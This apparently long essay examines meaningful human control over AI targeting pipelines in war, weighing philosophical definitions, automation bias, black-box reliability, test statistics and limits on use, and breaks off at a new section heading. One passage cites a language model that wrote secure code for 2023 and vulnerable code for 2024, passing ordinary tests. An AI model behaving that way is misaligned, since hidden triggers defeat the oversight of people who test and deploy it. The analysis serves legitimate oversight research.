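| People and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The operator knows that the detector mistakes water tanks for launchers at dusk |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | She can reject a target, and has the time and the records to judge it |
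| Explicit links connect what the system does to decisions by people aware of their responsibility | A log shows who chose the 150-metre rule, and that person knew its purpose |

The people involved have to know the limits of use and the system's general strengths and weaknesses.

Under the third property, responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. An operator with 20 seconds and a summary has full authority to reject the lorry but very little ability to tell whether she should. If the army holds her fully responsible, her responsibility exceeds her ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the civilian example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off an AI system's recommendations.

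The fourth property requires a forward and a backward link. The forward link means that people are aware of their moral responsibility when they make a decision that affects the system. The backward link means that an investigator can readily find the human decisions that led to any outcome. Good records can provide the backward link without the forward one. If an engineer chose 150 metres for a traffic survey and someone later copied the rule into the targeting pipeline, the log would identify the engineer, who had no idea that the number could help to kill anyone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that explicit links may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they consider them necessary for inspecting whether a system meets it.

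### Oversight, judgement and command

Writers often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Control is operational and takes place before or during use, while oversight is either policy and governance or review after the fact. Software that blocks every target on a no-strike list is control, and the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab is oversight. Attacking a system before release to find its weaknesses is also oversight, and it prevents harm only if someone then adds a control.

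The operator's approval is a form of control if she can actually stop a bad strike. Manheim and Homewood use the phrase "a veneer of human oversight" for cases where her job is to approve a decision the system has in effect already made. They also say that overseers generally need to understand a system's inputs, outputs and components, how the components interact, and how the whole system responds to change. By that standard, an auditor who has tested every stage of a pipeline separately isn't yet able to oversee the pipeline.

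Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful human control. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum quality for a person's involvement and depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for developing, selecting and engaging targets.

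American policy refers to human judgement instead of control. Control also requires that the person's judgement affect the outcome. An operator can judge a false summary carefully and still have no influence on whether the strike hits a school. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now combines the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from military doctrine, which uses "control" in a narrower sense. In Australian doctrine, command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, method and desired end of an operation and trusts subordinates to work out the details. Hepworth and colleagues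 argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They propose meaningful human command for more capable machines, under which a commander would mainly need to know her own intent, the limits she has set and how far she can trust whoever carries out that intent.

This criticism applies more to Article 36's demand for control over each attack than to tracking and tracing, which never required anyone to steer the machine. Trust is also harder to justify for a pipeline than for a subordinate, who shares the commander's training and can explain how she understood an order. A commander who intends to destroy launchers and spare schools still has to find out whether the pipeline would respond to the difference, which the tracking condition already requires it to do.

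### When the reasons do not settle the answer

A system can track the relevant reasons only if it is clear which reasons those are. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the framework. One difficulty is that the reasons that motivate people may differ from those that would justify their actions. A pipeline that served a commander's wish for revenge would track only the motivating kind.

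Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the problem that even when everyone agrees on the reasons, there may be no single best action. Suppose that striking the lorry now would probably save people in a nearby town but might kill a caretaker asleep in the yard, and that waiting for him to leave would risk losing the lorry. Reasonable people might find that neither consideration outweighs the other. The scoring model will still produce a number, and that number will depend on how somebody chose to weight the two considerations. The operator sees "priority 4 of 60" as though the evidence had settled the matter.

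A defender of tracking could reply that the system only has to exclude the actions the reasons rule out, and can leave the remaining choice to a person. That seems right for decision support. But the pipeline would have to recognise such cases and show the operator the considerations on both sides, which a single priority number can't do.

### Extending the will or offloading it

Wood (2026) thinks tracking is the wrong condition. A thermostat keeps an office at the temperature its owner has chosen. If a colleague with a medical condition visits, the owner has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat does not respond to that reason. Wood concludes that the owner still controls the thermostat and has just forgotten the colleague. Likewise, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but is criminally negligent.

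Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the system includes the owner, who would normally have responded to the colleague's needs. The disagreement is partly about the word "control", which Wood uses to mean control over a tool and they use to mean the kind of control that makes an outcome responsive to moral reasons.

Wood replaces tracking with a distinction between will-extending and will-offloading systems. A system extends its users' will if they know it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and use that knowledge to limit what can happen. Wood's example is an autonomous anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell a tank from a car, but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. A competent user would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night when no farmers are out. Nobody supervises the weapon after launch, but on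 Wood's account it is under meaningful human control. The user needs to know the conditions of use and the weapon's general weaknesses.

A system is will-offloading if people defer to it instead of deciding for themselves. Wood's main example is AI decision support, because the machine's recommendation comes first and shapes all the thinking that follows. Even if a person approves every strike, such a system may remove more human control than an autonomous weapon does.

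One objection is that a commander who sets a pipeline's thresholds is also extending her will. Wood replies that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, while people using decision support get involved only after the machine has produced its output. That describes typical use, but a commander could also launch the weapon on its default settings with little thought, or plan the use of a pipeline in detail. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether decision support extends or offloads the will, so the distinction applies to how people use a system more than to the system itself. The Israeli experiment that found no automation bias suggests that operators don't always defer to the machine.

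### Rules set in advance for agents

Chains of language-model agents raise a further problem because they may take hundreds of small steps between human decisions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) describes an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every message, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would not notice a leaked confidence until it was too late.

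Their solution is for her to write a normative agenda before the agent starts. It contains rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and consult her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda. She has to know her own commitments beforehand and be able to understand the record later. (Manheim and Homewood would class setting limits beforehand as control, although Baum and colleagues call it oversight.)

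They present this as tracking distal reasons, such as plans and values, rather than proximal reasons, such as the reason to brake now. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction and still not follow its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. If something goes wrong, the person who set the agenda owes an explanation even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

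The scheme suits correspondence because people usually notice mistakes and can correct them in the next version of the agenda. But a commander who checks the log finds out only after the strike that her agenda had no rule about old maps. Baum and colleagues themselves consider the danger that an agenda gives people an illusion of control. Still, a rule that sends any map entry older than a year back to its keeper would have kept the lorry out of the queue.

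### A mine, a shell, a dog, a missile and a pipeline

The table applies four of the definitions to the pipeline and to simpler cases. Wood discusses mines, artillery and missiles directly, but most of the other verdicts are inferences from the definitions. In the search dog case, a dog looks for explosives and soldiers blow up any bag it sits beside.

| Case | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | Tracking and tracing | Wood |
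|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank mine | No, if nobody can consider the target in time | Yes, if those who lay it can expect only tanks | Tracing yes, tracking only with fences or guards | Yes, with precautions |
| Artillery shell | Yes, if the crew know why this is the target | Yes | Yes, if an observer is watching the target | Yes |
| Search dog | Doubtful, since nobody knows why it chose this bag | Yes, if the handler knows how reliable it is | Yes, if it responds to explosives and nothing else | Yes |
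| Homing missile | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nothing else nearby looks like the target to its sensor | Yes |
| Pipeline with human approval | No, if the reasons on the screen are inadequate | No, if the operator can't judge lawfulness | No, if old records go unnoticed | No, if she defers to it |

The definitions differ most on landmines. Anyone can understand how a landmine works, and the soldier who lays it knows why it will explode. But it would explode under a school bus as readily as under a tank, so by itself it fails the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to fix this by changing the surroundings, for example by fencing off the road. Wood objects that requiring control over individual attacks would also rule out widely accepted weapons such as anti-missile systems, and is a ban in disguise. That objection is only partly fair to Article 36, which discusses such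 weapons in its paper and wants governments to define limits on targets and context that would ensure meaningful control.

The shell example shows why it matters what we count as part of the system. The shell can't respond to anything in flight, but an observer can tell the crew not to fire if a family walks into view. The missile is a slightly harder case because it follows heat or a radar echo, which might not come from an enemy aircraft. That doesn't matter in an otherwise empty sky, but it might if an airliner is nearby.

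The dog is most like the detector because its handler can't inspect how it reached its answer. If it has learned to sit whenever the handler slows down, it is responding to her suspicions instead of explosives, like the classifier that relied on snow. A handler can test for this by walking the dog past bags whose contents she doesn't know. She also works with the same dog for years, and its sense of smell is a single stage that doesn't depend on an old database.

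The pipeline is the only case in which a person approves each output immediately before the attack, yet she can lack control under all four definitions. If she were better informed, she could have control under each of them, but the reason would not be the same for all four. Article 36's definition requires her to have better reasons for attacking this target. Horowitz and Scharre's could be met with reliable facts and a well-tested system, and Wood's depends on whether she makes up her own mind.

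### A chain that nobody understands as a whole

Suppose four firms build the lorry pipeline. One engineer understands the detector, another the fusion rule, a third the map of military sites and a fourth the watch list. Each accepts responsibility for her own stage. The pipeline still fails the tracing condition, because that condition requires one person who understands the capabilities and effects of the whole system, and none of the four does.

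Horowitz and Scharre's definition is more lenient, because it lets people rely on each other and answer for their own parts. That works if every important fact belongs to somebody's part. But none of the four engineers would know if the watch list and the map were based on the same evidence, and each could honestly report that her stage was working. Tracing is the better condition here, because it shows that nobody's job includes the connections between stages.

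The army could appoint a fifth engineer to be responsible for the whole, but it is less clear what she would have to know. Kozlovski points out that "understand" could mean knowing how a system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic, and that the framework is deliberately vague on this so that it can suit different settings. If knowing typical behaviour is enough, the fifth engineer could qualify by running the whole chain on realistic cases, learning where it fails and finding out which records depend on which others. If she needs expert knowledge of the inner logic, she would have to know why the detector gave the lorry 0.83, and no pipeline containing such a network would meet the condition. The first reading fits the wording of the condition better, because the condition refers to capabilities and effects rather than computations.

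Even then, she would have to see herself as answerable for what the pipeline does. If she only writes a test report, and the commander who accepts the blame never reads it, the person who understands the pipeline is again not the person responsible for it. Her understanding also goes out of date whenever one of the firms retrains its model.

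## Does control require understanding the system's reasoning?

An engineer who ran the whole lorry pipeline on realistic cases could learn where it fails without ever learning why the detector gave the lorry 0.83. Many critics of military AI would say that the operator who approves the strike needs more than that. Their argument has four steps:

1. To control a decision, a person must be able to tell when to reject the system's output.
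2. To tell that, she needs the reasons behind the output.
3. The operator of an opaque pipeline doesn't have those reasons.
4. So she doesn't control the decisions she approves.

Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that officers who approve AI-generated targets verify nothing and are only "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect".

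But "the reasons behind the output" can mean either whatever in the model's computation produced the output or the evidence that the output is right, such as a clear picture of a launch tube. The operator certainly doesn't know how the computation produced the 0.83, but it isn't obvious that she needs to. She clearly needs the evidence, but whether she has it depends on what the interface shows her. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning. Responsible Statecraft switches between the two meanings. It points out that the laws of war assume an attacker can state the factual basis for believing that a target is military, but an operator could do that from a recent photograph without knowing anything about the model.

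### The intention gap

The best case for looking at the computation is *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion* (2026), an essay for MIT Technology Review by the neuroscientist Uri Maoz. Maoz thinks the debate about humans in the loop distracts from an "intention gap", in which the overseer can't tell before approving an action what the system is really pursuing, or whether that matches what she intended.

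In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to hit the sites that matter most to the enemy. The developers can't measure that directly, so they train the scoring model to predict which targets analysts approved in earlier campaigns. Analysts tended to approve sites with thick files, so the model learns to score those sites highly. In 950 of 1,000 test cases, it produces the ranking the commander would have wanted. In the other 50, it gives a high score to a site the enemy left years ago, because nobody closed the file.

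An operator who has approved twenty good recommendations can't tell from them which of the two aims the model follows, because either aim would have produced the same twenty. When the model makes a bad recommendation, the evidence on her screen will look excellent because the site is extensively documented.

One reply to Maoz is that a targeting model has no intentions to read. On this view, the model is a statistical system with weaknesses that engineers can measure, and talk of its aims encourages people to study it like a mind when they should be testing it. Mechanistic interpretability would still be welcome, since it doesn't require anyone to believe in machine minds, but control would be based on published error rates, known conditions of failure and adversarial testing. An army would also have to measure how often its existing human process harms civilians, and accept an AI component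 only if it did better at the same task.

Dropping the word "intention" doesn't close the gap, because a model that ranks sites higher for having thick files is still wrong for this commander. Testers could discover that without looking inside the model, by giving it abandoned sites with thick files and seeing how it ranks them. But somebody has to think of the test. The language model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024 would have passed every test that didn't mention 2024. So Maoz has a good argument for inspecting networks as well as testing them, but it doesn't establish that each operator needs the results of an inspection for each target.

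### Deciding before the system starts

People can exercise control before the moment of approval, which is where the first premise seems to place it. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, gives the example of Aegis, a naval weapon system that can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. The commander chooses "doctrines" in advance that set how much Aegis may do by itself against each kind of threat. In CODE, an American project for groups of drones, an operator draws a box on a map, and the drones search inside it and request confirmation before they attack.

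Davidovic doubts that having a human confirm each target makes a moral difference in itself. Suppose an operator targets a man because he is approaching a friendly base in enemy uniform with a rocket launcher. She could instead tell a defence system to engage anyone who fits that description. If the information is equally good and the system works at least as well without her, Davidovic sees no moral reason to require her confirmation.

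Late approval can also provide less control than it seems to, because developers test a system together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting good outputs, the developers change the display or the training until the operators stop rejecting them. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust a system whenever the target is beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. When the developers remove the misleading information, the testers rightly rely on the system more.

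The same adjustment could do harm. If a new display makes operators accept both right and wrong outputs more often, the test report may show more correct decisions even though operators are also approving more wrong strikes. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, predicts that at machine speed people will also bundle decisions together, defer too much to recommendations or change settings without permission, and so keep at best an illusion of control.

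The first premise is therefore too narrow, but its defenders can easily widen it to say that a person controls a decision if she can tell when to reject an output or can tell in advance where not to use the system. Someone who draws a box still has to know what the drones might mistake for an enemy inside it. Limits set in advance also work only against failures that somebody foresaw, and "launchers only, in this district only" would have let the lorry through. A person who sets limits in advance needs her knowledge earlier, but this doesn't settle whether she has to know the system's reasons.

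### Rejecting an output without knowing its cause

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a security service whose object detector flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone looks at the video, sees no weapon and rejects the flag without knowing what misled the detector. Petrov, too, could reject the missile warning in 1983 without diagnosing the software.

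Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong. An operator checks them against fresh imagery, without learning any of the model's reasons for recommending them, and rejects 80 of the wrong targets and 45 of the right ones. She approves the other 875, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

Operators sometimes have reason to reject a correct output. Military ethicists discuss "naked soldier" cases, in which a lawful target is bathing or enjoying the sunshine and it is unclear whether anyone should shoot him. Wood and Rebera point out that a system can identify the soldier correctly and miss what matters about the scene. Even a perfect explanation of the identification wouldn't help the operator in such a case.

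But her evidence has to come from outside the pipeline. If an analyst labelled the fresh image after reading the old map entry, the label is partly a copy of the entry it is supposed to check, like the database that had copied its entry from another. The output also has to be something people can check. A trained operator can recognise a launch tube, but nobody can see from a photograph that a man belongs to an armed group. Davidovic notes that one of the main attractions of AI is that it finds patterns people can't recognise. The operator may therefore have the least to check against in the cases where the system adds the most. An independent check of Lavender's names would have had to start with the raw intelligence, which officers said they weren't required to look at.

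### Guidance code and a bias towards shooting

The reply to Maoz relies heavily on the fact that officers have fired guided missiles for decades without understanding the guidance code. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk launch has to know what the missile can do, how it fails and what rules govern its use, and she is accountable for the launch on that basis.

The comparison between ranking systems and guidance systems has a weakness, because a guidance system doesn't choose the target. If it fails, the missile misses something that a person had decided to attack. A ranking system influences that decision, so if it fails, the officer may choose the wrong target and the missile may hit it as intended.

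Patriot is a closer comparison, since in automatic mode it fired at incoming threats unless a human overrode it. Breaking Defense, drawing on work by the researcher John Hawley, reports that much of the software behind the shooting down of a British Tornado in 2003 came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere. Almost everything on radar at that height would have been hostile, and letting one object through could have killed millions. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, but its software was still biased towards shooting. Neither army leaders nor operators understood this, and Patriot's celebrated performance in the first Gulf War gave them little reason to investigate.

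We can write such a bias as a threshold. If letting a hostile object through is M times as bad as shooting down a friendly one, the system should fire when the probability that an object is hostile is above

1 / (1 + M)

If M is 99, the system fires at anything more than 1 per cent likely to be hostile, whereas if M is 1, it fires only above 50 per cent. The screen would show the same word, "hostile", in both cases.

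The crews lacked one general fact about which mistakes the software was more likely to make. They could have used that fact without knowing the code or the reasons for any particular classification. The Patriot case is therefore evidence against the premise that control requires knowing the reasons behind each output, but it also shows that a good record in an earlier war isn't enough for control.

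### Trusting a reliable black box

Some philosophers think evidence of reliability can justify trust by itself. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this view, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, even if she can't follow the process. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

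- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experiments
- robustness analysis, which helps to show whether a result is just an artefact of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medicine and argue that explanations are not enough on their own. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first program's diagnosis, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against relying on heat maps, but a weaker one against relying on a scorecard that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are already accountable for how they use MRI scanners whose inner workings they can't fully explain.

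London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that opaque decisions are common in medicine, and that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to verify its accuracy.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that demanding explanations is self-defeating. An explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, but if we know that, we could program them as ordinary rules and wouldn't need an opaque model. This argument overlooks that people can recognize a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A doctor, for example, can see that bone density is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. Robbins also holds that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, rather than on who or what makes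 it. By that standard, a decision to kill someone would need an explanation if any decision does.

Even for reliabilists, high test accuracy isn't enough to justify believing a system's output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a 2016 neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy. When its makers retrained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original score wasn't just due to memorising the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of facial features. On this account, reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by a community of researchers.

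That seems right, but dismissing the classifier still requires some understanding of it. We have to know that it classifies people by their faces. We don't need to know why it selected a particular man, only what kinds of factors could have led it to do so.

A reliable system can also become unreliable over time. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a model that rightly treats doubtful scans from one neighbourhood as severe cancer because a toxic factory stands there. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still treats those scans the same way. Patients have operations they don't need, and it is hard to tell afterwards which operations were unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose the problem, and no army could run such a trial on air strikes. They accept that doctors used aspirin long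 before anyone understood it, but how aspirin works doesn't change, whereas many models change as they receive new data.

A more basic difficulty is what epistemologists call the generality problem. Any output belongs to many classes of cases, and the system may be more reliable in some than in others. Suppose the detector is right about 95 per cent of lorries in general, 80 per cent of lorries under tarpaulins and 55 per cent of lorries under tarpaulins at dawn. The lorry in the yard, under a tarpaulin at dawn, belongs to all three classes. The operator should presumably use the last figure if it is based on enough test cases, but to choose it she has to know that tarpaulins and low light affect the detector. That is much less than knowing why the detector produced 0.83, but more than knowing its overall accuracy.

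Even a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that reliably detects a high risk of infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both can say they are putting safety first. Similarly, an operator could be justified in believing the lorry is a launcher and still have to weigh the strike against the risk to the caretaker in the yard.

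### Whether people are any more transparent

Durán and Jongsma also cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that AI must meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. No one can inspect the brain of an analyst who says the yard is a depot, and the analyst's own account of how she reached that view may be wrong. If this kind of opacity ruled out control, no commander could have controlled a decision that depended on a subordinate.

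This refutes any argument that control requires understanding the computation itself. It is weaker against the argument that control requires evidence, because commanders do ask subordinates for evidence. An analyst may not know what really convinced her, but she can name the file she used, look up its date and go back to the image.

People and machines also make different mistakes. In *Why You Can't Just Swap Humans for AI*, Woods (2026) reports the view of Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, that organisations developed peer review, hierarchies and compliance rules to compensate for human failings such as fatigue, forgetfulness and inconsistency. Those checks work because people fail in predictable ways. If analysts get careless towards the end of a shift, an army can shorten the shift. A detector doesn't get tired, but it may mistake every lorry under a new kind of netting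 for a launcher, on every screen at once, and a second reader who uses the same detector may not notice. Asking for different checks on something that fails differently isn't a double standard, though the double-standard argument does show that these checks needn't include being able to read the system's reasoning.

### Handlers and commanders

Two papers from July 2026 accept that many military systems will stay opaque and look for ways to use them responsibly. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that familiarity with such systems matters more than transparency, and proposes that soldiers treat them as handlers treat military dogs. A handler can't see how the dog reaches its decisions, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave and when to keep it on the leash.

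Handlers would therefore join the system while developers were still training it. They would learn what data it trained on, try to trick it and watch it make mistakes. In the field they would decide whether to use it and bear responsibility for what it did, and afterwards help with repairs and have a say in retraining. Wood admits that the comparison has limits. Unlike a dog's mistake, a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, but AI systems make them because of bad data, deliberately poisoned data or electronic warfare. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines, as when one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

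Familiarity also depends on feedback. A dog handler soon finds out whether a bag contained explosives, but an officer who approves strikes on suspected militants may never learn who the dead men were. After thousands of approvals, she could feel she knows the system well and still be no better at predicting its mistakes. The handler model therefore suits the lorry detector, whose labels she can compare with images, better than a system that scores people for membership of an armed group.

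The other paper, by Wood and Rebera, starts from the default that, other things being equal, opaque systems should not be deployed. The main reason to depart from it is that people have a limited supply of good judgement. Wood and Rebera imagine a commander who can manage the threats she faces now but expects that another front would overwhelm her. If subordinates and more predictable systems can't help, she may give an opaque system a limited task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, and save her judgement for other decisions. She still shouldn't deploy it without a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make.

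Wood and Rebera picture judgement as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. A commander who has delegated tasks should end the day close to 0, and if she has much left, she delegated more than she needed to. This seems a poor rule for war. Keeping a reserve would be safer, because she can't know in the morning what will happen in the evening, and a commander close to 0 is badly placed to notice that a system has gone wrong or that she is exhausted.

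The view also depends on a skill that AI may weaken. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders learn through practice to grasp a whole situation quickly, and that working with AI gradually erodes this ability. Wood and Rebera think their default against deployment reduces this danger, because commanders would keep making most decisions themselves, but they admit they have no sure remedy if a commander always delegates the same task.

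### If the operator does need the system's reasons

Explanation research may eventually give operators these reasons. Steerling-8B shows that a capable language model can be largely readable, and Maoz wants much more research of this kind. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that even approximate explanations can provide knowledge if people treat them as approximations and test them. Wood warns that a system whose explanations turn out to be wrong may lose more trust than one that never offered any.

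Others would say that the armed forces already have enough reasons for their targeting decisions. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* stresses that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review targets and commanders make the final decision. That describes the procedure, but not what any of these people know about a particular target. In Minab, the analyst's 2019 note never reached the official target database.

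Anyone who accepts all three premises, and thinks that nobody should use lethal force without control, has to conclude that armed forces shouldn't select targets with opaque pipelines at all, even with another approval step. Rudin's argument against black boxes in high-stakes decisions would lead to much the same conclusion. Davidovic doesn't accept the argument, but still thinks there may be cases where people shouldn't use AI, such as killer robots that use facial recognition. Responsible Statecraft asks for disclosure of algorithms after strikes, independent investigations, export controls and liability under a treaty, rather than a ban. But disclosure can't reveal why a network made a particular classification if even its developers don't know.

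A ban on all opaque models would be consistent, but it would rule out a lorry detector whose labels an operator can check against a good image, and it would do nothing about an outdated entry in an ordinary database, like the one in Minab. A narrower rule would prohibit lethal use when the operator has neither the system's reasons nor adequate evidence from outside it. This rule would prohibit the use of Lavender as +972's sources described it, but could allow the lorry pipeline if the operator had dated records and an image of the yard from that morning.

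The disagreement is therefore about the second premise, that a person needs the reasons behind an output to know when to reject it. Most of the writers who dispute the argument could accept the first premise if it allowed for decisions made in advance, and few would deny that today's operators can't see why a detector gave a particular score. The second premise is false as a general claim, because the person who saw no weapon in the video had all she needed to reject the output. It is much more plausible when the output is a judgement that nobody can check by looking, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group.

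## Control without inspection: testing, limits on use and checks on inputs

An army that cannot tell why its detector gives a particular score can still test the pipeline, limit where and how often people use it, and check the records that go into it. Each measure stops only some mistakes, and for several measures simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many.

### How much a clean test record proves

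When a system gets through n test cases without a mistake, its true failure rate may still be well above zero. Testers therefore ask how high the rate could be before such a clean record became very unlikely. If the system fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

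p = 3/n

which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases without a single failure. If one case fails, they need about 4,700.

Even good systems can miss this standard. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases on average has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance. Bad systems are much easier to identify, because ten failures in the first 100 cases are enough to conclude that the failure rate is above 5 per cent.

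Someone also has to know the right answer for every case. At half an hour each, 3,000 answers would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one person's working time. Testers can't save time by using 3,000 frames from three drone flights, because results for frames from the same flight tend to be right or wrong together. When developers retrain the model, the count starts again from zero.

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 1,000 strikes would produce one mistake on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. At the same failure rate, those strikes would have produced 13 or 14 mistakes on average.

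Suppose four firms each test their own stage of the lorry pipeline on 3,000 cases without a failure. Each can quote an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its stage's failure rate, and the four bounds add up to 0.4 per cent for the whole chain. But each firm's method produces a false bound up to 5 per cent of the time, so confidence that all four bounds are correct is only about 80 per cent.

Analysing all four results together gives a tighter limit. If each stage failed in one of every 1,000 cases on average, the four would almost never all produce clean records, so a direct calculation puts the sum of the four failure rates below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

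Both calculations assume that each firm tested its stage on the inputs it will receive in the pipeline. The firm that supplies the database match probably used records with correct positions, but in the pipeline its software also has to handle a lorry that the fusion step has joined to a stranger's phone. They also assume that the chain fails only when a stage fails, but two databases can each perform as promised and still mislead an operator if one copied the other. Testing the whole chain on 3,000 realistic cases avoids both problems, though the testers need access to all four products and have to know what was really in each yard.

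### Why test results expire in a war

The bound applies only if future cases resemble the test cases. Suppose a detector fails on 1 image in 2,000 in clear weather and 1 in 50 in blowing dust. If 1 per cent of the test images contain dust, the average failure rate is 0.07 per cent. If the army then fights in a place where 40 per cent of images contain dust, the rate rises to 0.83 per cent, about twelve times as high, although the model has not changed.

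Real detectors have done worse in new surroundings. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first Maven models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent.

Unlike dust, an enemy tries to fool the detector. If a new kind of netting hides one lorry, the enemy will put it on every lorry, and a failure that was rare in the tests becomes normal. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. War also changes how buildings are used. If families shelter in an empty barracks, a test that counts "barracks" as the right answer will mark the wrong output as correct.

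Testers can respond by repeating the test on fresh cases. A weekly test of 300 cases could show at best that the current failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take ten weeks at that pace, and by then the early cases would be out of date.

### Limits on use

Since testing can't guarantee a very low failure rate for long, an army also has to limit the harm failures can do. The table lists examples of such limits for the lorry pipeline.

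| Limit | What enforcing it depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target type: missile launchers only | The detector's label | The detector labels an ordinary lorry as a launcher |
| Area: one district | Correct coordinates | A school stands inside the district |
| Duration: permission ends at 6 pm | A clock | Someone moves into the building at noon |
| Number: 20 strikes | A counter | Up to 20 strikes are wrong |
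| Default of no action | A rule that no reply, a missing record or a lost connection means no strike | The operator approves a mistake |

Software enforces a limit on target types using the detector's own label, so the limit can fail if the label is wrong. Limits on time and number rely on a clock and a counter, which work even when the detector performs badly.

Limiting the number of strikes also reduces the accuracy needed to keep expected mistakes at a given number. A system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would be expected to make one mistake in 20 strikes, the same number as a system that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time would make in 1,000. With a cap of 20 strikes, the army doesn't have to prove the lower error rate, which it may be unable to do.

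However, caps conflict with the reason for buying these systems. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use them to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A commander who is behind schedule will want to raise the cap, so any increase should probably require approval from someone outside the operation.

Doing nothing is a sensible default for a strike on a building, because the building will still be there tomorrow, but it would be a bad default for a gun that has two or three seconds to stop a missile. Where the software can carry out everything after the operator's approval, as Palantir staff described to Rozouvan, the limits have to apply before she can approve, because there may be no later chance for anyone to notice a breach.

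Hudson proposes that, after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military be required to suspend the system in comparable missions, commission an independent review of the data and approval process, and explain the system's role publicly. Hudson models this on the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. Hudson also cites advice from the Red Cross to re-test or suspend military AI when concerns arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

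Such a rule can't prevent the first disaster, and officials would argue about which missions are comparable. But Minab was hit on the first day of a campaign that went on to include 13,500 strikes. The rule is attractive because a suspension then would have affected nearly all of them, and commanders would resist it for the same reason.

### Checks on what goes in

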